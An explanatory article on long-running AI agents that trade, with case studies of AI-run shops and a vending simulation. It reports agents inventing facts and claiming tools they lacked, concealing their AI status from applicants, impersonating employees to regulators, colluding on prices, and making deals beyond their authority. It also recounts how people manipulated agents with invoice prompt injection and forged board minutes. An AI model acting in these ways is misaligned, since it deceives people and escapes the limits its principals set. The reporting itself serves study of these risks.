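# Persistent AI agents that negotiate and transact

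## What changes when an AI agent acts over time

A persistent AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal on someone's behalf for weeks or months and keeps a memory, money and business relationships throughout. It can buy, sell, bargain and hire. The technology is new. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, dates OpenAI's first agent to January 2025. That agent, Operator, types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser. Since then, companies have put agents in charge of small shops, let them haggle with one another and begun to write payment rules for them. Much of the thinking about how to supervise language models developed around programs that answer a question and stop, and a good deal of it does not apply to persistent agents.

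That simpler program is a single-turn assistant, a model that answers one request and leaves any action to the reader. It can name the cheapest timber supplier, but the reader decides whether to order. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a description of the situation and picks an action, such as sending an email, placing an order or paying a bill. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop starts again. A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps its goal, memory and resources across many interactions and needs no new request for each step. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the other party to a deal is the counterparty. Delegation is the transfer of a task, with authority to act, from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another.

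### Three cases that test the definition

The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as persistent if it has an identity that survives a restart, owns lasting records that it can change, and uses those records in later action. A chatbot that remembers its user is vegetarian and leaves meat out of next week's recipes would qualify. But it pursues no goal between conversations, holds no money, and does nothing until somebody types. For questions about money and obligations, the narrower definition seems more useful, because it treats this chatbot as a single-turn assistant with saved notes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a reason to draw the line there. It separates six kinds of persistence, including memory of past encounters and authority that outlives the original interaction, and argues that lasting permissions bring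 a different kind of risk from lasting memory.

A scheduled script fails the test for the opposite reason. A script that pays the rent each month has standing access to a bank account and may run unattended for a decade, but it makes no choices, and its owner can predict everything it will do. If a programmer replaces the fixed rule with a language model that reads the bills each morning, decides which to pay and then wipes its memory, the result is an AI agent that could do real damage. It is still not persistent, because nothing it learns on Monday can affect what it does on Tuesday. Ding and colleagues also hold that an agent doesn't have to run continuously to be persistent. An agent that runs once a day counts if it keeps its records between runs.

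An agent is clearly persistent when, for example, the owner of a furniture workshop gives it a bank card and tells it to keep the workshop supplied with timber for a year at the lowest cost. The goal, the memory and the money all last, and the agent places orders without a request for each one. The language model inside it may not last the year. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which proposes a test of whether agents keep a stable identity, starts from the observation that an agent can outlive a chat, a model version or the machine it runs on. If the developer swaps in a new model in June, the sawmill still deals with the workshop's agent, which has the same card and order book but may behave differently.

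### Five differences

**An early error stays in the records.** In February the workshop's agent misreads a quotation and notes that a sawmill delivers in three days, when the sawmill needs thirty. A single-turn assistant would give one wrong answer, but the agent plans every later order around the wrong figure, and by April it is paying a rival sawmill for rush deliveries. An attacker can also plant a false record through prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads to make it act against its principal's wishes. For example, an invoice might include a line, too faint for a human to notice, telling any AI system that the supplier's bank details have changed. The line may have no effect that day. As Ding and colleagues point out, a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker has gone, and filtering the current input will not help, because the harm is already in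 the agent's memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes how an agent can lose a safety rule without any attacker. Agents compress their history to save space, and a compression method that keeps what the task needs may drop a safety rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it.

A supervisor therefore has to check the agent's records as well as its answers, including where each entry came from, what the agent did because of it, and whether anyone can undo those actions. There is little research on how to undo them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 offered a way to roll back decisions based on bad state, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. The review doesn't claim to be exhaustive, but it deliberately searched for such work, which makes the low count more significant. It also considers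 the objection that most stored state is disposable and can simply be overwritten, which is reasonable for a user's taste in recipes but much less so for a supplier's bank details.

**The agent holds money between tasks.** Bad advice does no harm until a person acts on it, and that person may well notice the mistake first. An agent with a card can turn a bad judgement into a payment within seconds, perhaps while nobody is watching, and it still has the card afterwards. Permissions also tend to last longer than they are needed. A login that the workshop granted for one trade fair may still work months later. The natural remedy is a mandate, a record made in advance of what the agent may do and within what limits. Payment companies have begun to build mandates that the user signs cryptographically. A limit works even if nobody understands why the model chose as it did. But at eight orders a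 day, a limit of $500 per order allows $4,000 a day and nearly $1.5 million a year, so the mandate also needs a limit on total spending and an expiry date.

**Counterparties return and remember.** A sawmill that deals repeatedly with the workshop's agent can learn how much the workshop is willing to pay. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still make the deal. Suppose the workshop would pay at most $1,200 for a load of oak and the sawmill would accept no less than $900. The $300 gap is the bargaining surplus, and the agreed price divides it. At $1,000, the workshop gains $200 and the sawmill $100. If the agent is short of oak in March and agrees to $1,150, the workshop pays $150 more for that load than it would have at $1,000. The sawmill also learns that the workshop is willing to pay at least $1,150, and it can open at that price in April and every month after.

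Hadfield and Koh add that a principal can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than the principal is, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Principals can choose a human negotiator's temperament only within practical limits, but in principle few such limits apply to AI agents, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom. If the workshop and the sawmill each send an agent that insists on $200 of the $300 surplus, no price satisfies both and the whole surplus is lost.

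Repeated dealings also allow collusion, in which competitors coordinate, by agreement or tacitly, to keep prices above the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms reached such prices in repeated games. An inspector who looked at any single sale might find nothing wrong, so oversight needs records that cover many deals. Counterparties also want records so that they can refuse to trade with an agent that has cheated before. It isn't obvious how long such records should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should be blacklisted permanently, and they note that agents might learn to erase or falsify their own histories.

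**Other people bear the consequences.** When the agent books a haulier and then cancels, the loss falls on a haulier who has already turned down other work and never chose to rely on an AI system. Someone has to be liable for that loss. Ordinary agency law holds a principal to acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have, and courts have started to work out who is bound by contracts that software makes. Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing rules will settle much when the instruction is as broad as "go make $1 million", because it is unclear where such authority ends and because few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control. They set out two options. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or firm who answers for all it does, or it could make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize. Registration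 would need an agent identifier, a checkable label that links an agent to the party responsible for it. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh found that this infrastructure did not yet exist.

**Supervision comes late.** By the time the owner reads a summary on Friday, the agent has placed forty orders. With a single-turn assistant, oversight mostly means reading the answer before anyone uses it. To oversee the agent the same way, the owner would have to approve every order, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over. More likely, she approves the large orders beforehand and checks a sample of the rest afterwards. Sampling is weak because, as *The Horizon Gap* points out, unattended systems accumulate risk that no single step reveals. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an engineering paper, objects to the common design in which the same process executes a task and assesses whether it is complete. It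 proposes splitting long work into steps that are each audited independently. Such an audit might well catch the wrong delivery time in February, but it would not recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. To contain that kind of loss, the owner depends on the limits she set before the agent started.

### The arithmetic of long runs

If each decision is right with probability p, independently of the others, then t decisions are all right with probability pᵗ. An agent that places eight orders a day makes roughly 3,000 decisions a year. If each decision is 99.9% reliable, the probability that the agent makes no mistakes all year is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

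The same formula also gives H, the number of decisions an agent can make before its chance of a clean record falls to s: H = ln(s) / ln(p). At 99.9% reliability per decision, that chance falls to 50% after about 693 decisions, which is less than three months of orders. At 99.99%, it takes about 6,931 decisions, or well over two years. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this relation and draws the optimistic conclusion that a gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes.

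The 5% figure is the chance of a year without any mistakes, which is more than the workshop needs. The expected number of mistakes is three. If they are a surplus box of screws, a late reply and some slightly overpriced pine, the year was still a success, because none of them affected the outcome the owner cares about. Other errors do matter, but the agent or the owner can notice and correct them. The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, that a single error makes the task fail and that the model never corrects itself. If checks catch nine in ten mistakes before they do harm, the rate of harmful mistakes drops to one in 10,000, and the chance of a year without one rises to 74%. The owner should worry less about the number of errors than about the largest one that nobody catches, which a spending limit helps contain.

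Errors can also be linked in a more worrying way, with earlier mistakes making later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, beyond the decline caused by length alone. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason at length before they answer did not, so it would be wrong to assume that a current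 agent compounds its errors in this way. The workshop's February slip is harder to catch, though. A reasoning model can recheck a sum, but it can't tell that its note "delivers in three days" is a misreading unless it goes back to the quotation.

*The Horizon Gap* treats the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step as only a "useful null model". The evidence it reviews suggests that runs either go fine or derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. Hadfield and Koh observe that when many businesses run copies of the same agent, the copies may make mistakes together, in which case the errors do not cancel out.

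### Gaps in the instruction

An agent that misreads a price quote has clearly made a mistake. Trouble also arises when an agent's instructions don't determine what it should do, and making the agent more reliable doesn't solve these problems.

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another, has its own interests, and knows or does things the other cannot see. The usual remedy is a contract that ties a hired manager's reward to the owner's success, but any such contract is incomplete because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every case. The instruction "Keep the workshop in timber at the lowest cost" leaves open whether the agent may buy cheap oak of doubtful origin or tell a sawmill about a rival offer that does not exist, so the agent's own actions settle the matter. Human employees rely on shared norms in such cases, so no one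 has to tell a buyer not to bribe the sawmill's clerk. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers might build the same competence into AI agents, but leave the question open.

An AI agent's goals are specified incompletely at two stages. The developer trains the model on rewards that can only approximate what the developer wants, which Hadfield and Koh regard as closely analogous to an incomplete contract. The owner then adds her own partial instruction. They conclude that AI agents do optimise, but that nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

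The economist's standard model of a rational agent pursuing a goal describes persistent AI agents rather well in some respects. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives using the actions and information available to them, which is close to how economists define an agent. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose much as a maximiser of expected utility would. Shirking may even be less of a problem with AI agents than with people. Most people dislike work, so employers monitor them, but a developer can in principle design an AI agent with no aversion to work.

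Hadfield and Koh still doubt that economists can simply relabel their existing models to cover AI agents, for four reasons. First, there is little evidence about AI behaviour, and some of it is unfavourable. Other researchers dispute that language models have stable preferences at all, and the top model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on a test of economic reasoning in strategic settings. Second, AI models change quickly, so findings go out of date. Third, small departures from human behaviour may grow large once many agents respond to one another. Fourth, training can have unintended effects. For example, a model that researchers had tuned to write insecure code went on to suggest hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles.

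The 2024 test score is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, as their own point about rapid change implies. The worry about unintended effects of training applies to capable models too, and is the most important of these reasons for an agent with a payment card. It also limits the economist's remedies. A bonus or the threat of dismissal works on someone with something to gain or lose, but an agent that owns nothing has nothing to forfeit, so such incentives have to fall on the developer or the principal.

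### How long agents now work unaided

A year is far longer than anything researchers have measured well. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Part of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 that would take a person eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model runs. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) repeats Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that its model had worked alone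 for more than 30 hours to build one messaging app.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models lag on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

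Figures from real work look less impressive than METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses in-house data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in practice. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and researchers choose which ones to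 delegate, but agents do seem to perform worse in real work than on the chart.

The chart is probably an even worse guide for an agent in a market. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's account of how its original tasks differed from real ones. None involved other autonomous agents, few required the efficient use of a limited resource, and very few penalized a mistake. The workshop's agent would face all three conditions when buying oak on a budget from a sawmill that has its own agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds the public evidence substantially stronger for bounded episodes than for managing obligations over weeks or months, and managing obligations is most of what the workshop's agent would do.

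## Project Vend and Andon Market: agents that run a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business for such tests, but a real shop exposes an agent to situations that nobody thought to simulate. The stakes were low, but the shop's balance and notes carried over from week to week, and returning customers remembered which arguments had worked on the agent.

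### How the office shop worked

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on the workplace chat service Slack. Claudius could also search the web and change prices at the checkout. The shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once, so it had a tool for saving and looking up notes, such as the current balance and the projected cash flow.

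Claudius could make terrible deals, but it could not pay for anything on its own. Its email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs staff also restocked the shelves. Anthropic later gave Claudius a web browser but still no means of payment, so that a human would see each purchase first.

### The first phase

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it refused to help with orders for harmful substances. But the shop lost money. An employee's joke request for a tungsten cube led to more orders for heavy metal objects, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the objects cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits, such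 as when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and other customers then cited those codes to negotiate lower prices for themselves. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It failed to retain a correct conclusion, which is the opposite of the error in the imaginary workshop, where the agent kept a false note for months.

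For a time Claudius also told customers to pay into an account on Venmo, a payment app, that did not exist.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded an invented meeting at which security staff explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius then resumed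 running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The set-up misled Claudius in places (its instructions mentioned email, but it was really using Slack), which may have contributed. The episode ended because of a false entry in the agent's own records, and a future false entry might not help.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) suggests that these problems are not limited to one older model. It covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where the start-up had tried six different models. By August 2025 the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered a thousand of these for $1,000, then persuaded the agent to accept the new credit as payment for the order. This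 left him with almost $49,000 in credit without having paid anything. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5, described in detail a purchasing tool that it did not have and maintained the claim when a member of staff challenged it.

Both companies suspect that the models give stock away because developers train chatbots to please the person they are talking to.

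### The second phase

Anthropic also had a more hopeful explanation, that Claudius had lacked the tools and routines of a proper business. *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes what happened when Anthropic supplied them. Anthropic upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database for tracking orders and deliveries, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and the ability to create payment links, so that customers paid before Claudius ordered anything for them. It also told Claudius to check costs and delivery times with its research tools before answering product requests. Quoted prices rose and waiting times lengthened, but the quotes were now realistic.

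The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Across all sites combined, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic counts the forced checks among the changes that helped most. Its staff watched the shop closely and may well be right, but the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same few months and had no comparison shop where it changed only one of them. Its employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits whatever the software did. One message from the period reports revenue of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, a total small enough for a few persistent pranksters to affect.

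### A chief executive built on the same model

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, partly to stop the giveaways. This second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel of their own.

Under Cash, its new boss, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. Cash refused over a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals and a refusal rate of only about one in nine. But the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled, and each of these gives up the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does.

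Whether the shop became less generous overall depends on how many discounts and refunds it had been giving. If it had been giving D discounts and R refunds a month, and each cost the shop about the same, an 80% fall in discounts and a tripling of refunds would change the total by 2R − 0.8D. The total would therefore fall only if refunds had been less than 40% as common as discounts. Since a refund usually costs more than a discount, the real threshold is lower. Some refunds are good business, for instance when an order never arrives. Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money despite its chief executive.

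Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many weaknesses. A supervisor helps only when it catches mistakes the worker misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad deals, and their misses are independent, only 9% of bad deals get past both. If they miss the same deals, 30% still get through. The requests that reached Cash were also a biased sample, because a customer had usually persuaded Claudius first, and an argument that had worked on Claudius had a good chance of working on Cash. Cash had different instructions and did refuse some requests, but its refusal rate of one in nine suggests that its judgment was still too close to Claudius's.

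Copies of a model can also encourage each other's bad habits. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts eventually stopped these conversations. Andon Labs saw something similar in a deployment with a chief executive agent and two subordinates. When human staff were slow to process some refunds, the chief executive described the delay as a nuclear apocalypse and filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks. The language was usually most extravagant when agents wrote to one another. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw a subordinate try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive.

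The forced checks relied on information from outside the model rather than a second opinion from the same model. For example, Claudius had to look up a supplier's price before quoting one for a tungsten cube. A customer who convinced Claudius that they deserved a bargain still could not change the supplier's price.

Dividing the work also helped. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, with its own design tools, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Some tungsten cubes did too, although that became much easier once Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them in-house. The split gave each agent less to keep track of and didn't require either to have better judgment than the other.

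### Deals it had no authority to make

Better tools did little to help the agents recognize what they were entitled to do. An engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash responded enthusiastically and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. At $0.80 a pound, for example, the shop would owe $60. Because the shop would never handle the onions, the contract was a bet on their price, which a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans. Neither agent noticed the problem until another employee told them, and Cash then called off the deal. Even without the law, a mandate to run an office snack shop hardly covers commodity speculation. Whether the contract would have bound the shop is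 a separate question, similar to ones courts have already had to decide about trading software.

When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed to message the thieves, whom it could not identify. It also offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway, though Cash's record suggests that this would have been a weak safeguard.

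The oddest of these failures happened before Cash became chief executive, when Claudius held a staff vote on what to call the new executive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. The employee then suggested changing the name to a colleague's. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that the colleague had won the job. The people running the project had to retake control.

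Rules against futures contracts and low wages would deal with the onion and security officer cases, though someone would have to think of each rule in advance. The election shows a deeper problem, because Claudius couldn't check who had the authority to give it which instructions. Andon Labs ran into the same problem when its software showed agents only the display names of Slack users. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The shop lost nothing, because a human still had to complete every purchase. That safeguard didn't depend on the model's judgement, and Andon Labs plans to keep it for high-stakes actions.

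### The Wall Street Journal's test

Anthropic had tested its model with its own employees, who were friendly adversaries, and had reported the results itself. In November 2025 it gave a vending machine to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, which Anthropic did not control. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, republished by To Vima, describes three weeks with two versions of Claudius. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

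The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules strictly until nearly 70 journalists joined the handful of people who could write to it. One journalist spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which went to staff for free, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 spending limit, so either the limit failed or a person let the order through.

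The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and included another agent, Seymour Cash. It resisted persuasion for a while. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet machine produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of a fictitious board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted it and everything became free again.

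Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Anthropic added that this version had fewer guardrails than the models it sells. A full context window could explain why the agent forgot an instruction, but it does less to explain the forged minutes, because an agent that remembered every instruction would still have had no way to tell whether the board existed.

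The newsroom's losses are no guide to what an ordinary shop would lose, because few shops have 70 customers who all hope to see them fail in an entertaining way. But the journalists had little to gain and sent the PlayStation back. A shop that deals with the public will meet fewer people who try this hard, but some of them will do it for the money.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs followed with a larger experiment, Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district managed by an agent named Luna. It opened on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card and the goal of making a profit. The founders told the *Observer*, in *Meet Luna, an A.I.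 Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they want to learn what such agents can handle before the agents become common, and that they have no plans for a chain of shops.

Luna found painters and contractors, chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It did not always tell the applicants that it was an AI. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a candidate who remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. A summary of Andon Labs' launch post, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, indicates that Luna withheld this fact when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. If so, this is more troubling than Claudius's blue blazer, because Claudius was confused, whereas Luna withheld the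 truth to serve its goal. A rule requiring disclosure would be easy to write into such an agent's instructions.

Luna chose odd stock, including a large number of candles and 1,000 toilet-seat covers that it had bought for the staff bathroom and then listed as merchandise. It also scheduled staff so badly that the shop closed for three days in its first weeks. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, also lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, although the entry is an AI-generated summary.

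It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when its tools fail or the strategy is unclear. An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. It also quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI held a checklist. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

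### A human employer and the first dismissal

The staff take instructions from Luna, but Andon Labs employs them. According to Fortune (2026), they have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages. Workers can also complain to the company. Luna paid its one male employee $24 an hour and two women $22, and said the gap was due to his greater experience. Three people are far too few to show whether that was discrimination, but if it was, a court could hold Andon Labs responsible.

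In August 2026 Luna recommended its first dismissal. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), and Luna had responded with months of warnings and extra training. It had also written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether to keep the worker. Luna then advised dismissal, and people at the company reviewed that advice before acting on it. Headlines about an AI firing a human leave out most of this, including that Andon Labs' instructions pointed Luna fairly strongly towards dismissal.

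Andon Labs could not explain how the policy had disappeared from Luna's memory. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, adds that Luna then rushed to choose a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. He worries about later models, which he says developers are increasingly training to pursue goals ruthlessly. Luna's patience does little to settle that worry, because forgetting the policy would have made Luna look lenient regardless of its character.

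### Results so far

Andon Market has not made a profit. It lost about $13,000 in roughly its first two weeks. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna put the break-even point at about $500 a day, which looks too low if it refers to sales. Sales at that level would bring in $15,000 over a 30-day month, and half of that would go to rent. One clerk at $22 an hour for eight hours a day would cost another $5,280, leaving $2,220 for stock and everything else.

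By September the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. With sales that don't cover even that cost, the shop is a long way from saving anyone money. It may also have lost more than the $40,000 drop implies, because five months' rent alone comes to $37,500 and it isn't clear that Luna's account pays it. Human shopkeepers fail too, and nobody has run the same boutique with a human manager for comparison.

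The same month, Andon Labs began to offer outsiders Pion, the software it uses to run its businesses. Its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations all use Pion, and the company admits that they still lose money, as *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports. Andon Labs now has a reason to promote its product as well as its safety argument, so its future reports should be read more carefully, though so far it has been quite willing to publish embarrassing results.

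The café opened in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an agent named Mona. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, and Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

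By November the café was still unprofitable, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) explains that Mona had noticed over the summer that unsold pastries were being thrown away. To eliminate the waste, it stopped ordering all fresh food and kept only a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that does not spoil. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

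## Vending-Bench Arena: agents that compete for a simulated year

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives an AI agent a vending machine and a simulated year to make money from it. Andon Labs can restart the simulation from the same first day to compare models, which isn't possible with the Stockholm café. The Arena version puts several agents' machines at one location and lets the agents email each other. In many games, they have used those emails to fix prices.

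### The rules

In the current version, described on Andon Labs' web page *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine's spot in San Francisco. The fee totals $730 over the year, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

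Some suppliers are dishonest and quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and the honest ones negotiate hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly, mostly because it trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' account of how GPT-5.1 paid one supplier too early and then found that the firm had closed down.

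A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the money in the agent's bank account on the last day, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count, and a good reputation helps only if it has brought in cash by then.

### Breakdowns in the 2025 version

The first version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), tested whether a model could keep doing easy tasks for months. It ran nine models five times each. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. The model's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with.

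Failures typically began when an agent tried to fill the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier would confirm an order and give an expected date, and the agent would assume that the goods had come that morning, although they might not arrive until later in the day. When the attempt failed, the agents tended to treat the error as a catastrophe instead of checking again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet announced that it had closed the business, then reported a financial crime to the FBI because the $2 fee was still leaving its account. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had charged it and sent nothing, and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the delivery arrived.

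Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents' sales stopped because their memory filled up. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. Sonnet's memory filled up on day 51, on average, but its sales didn't stop until day 102. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a larger memory, it did worse.

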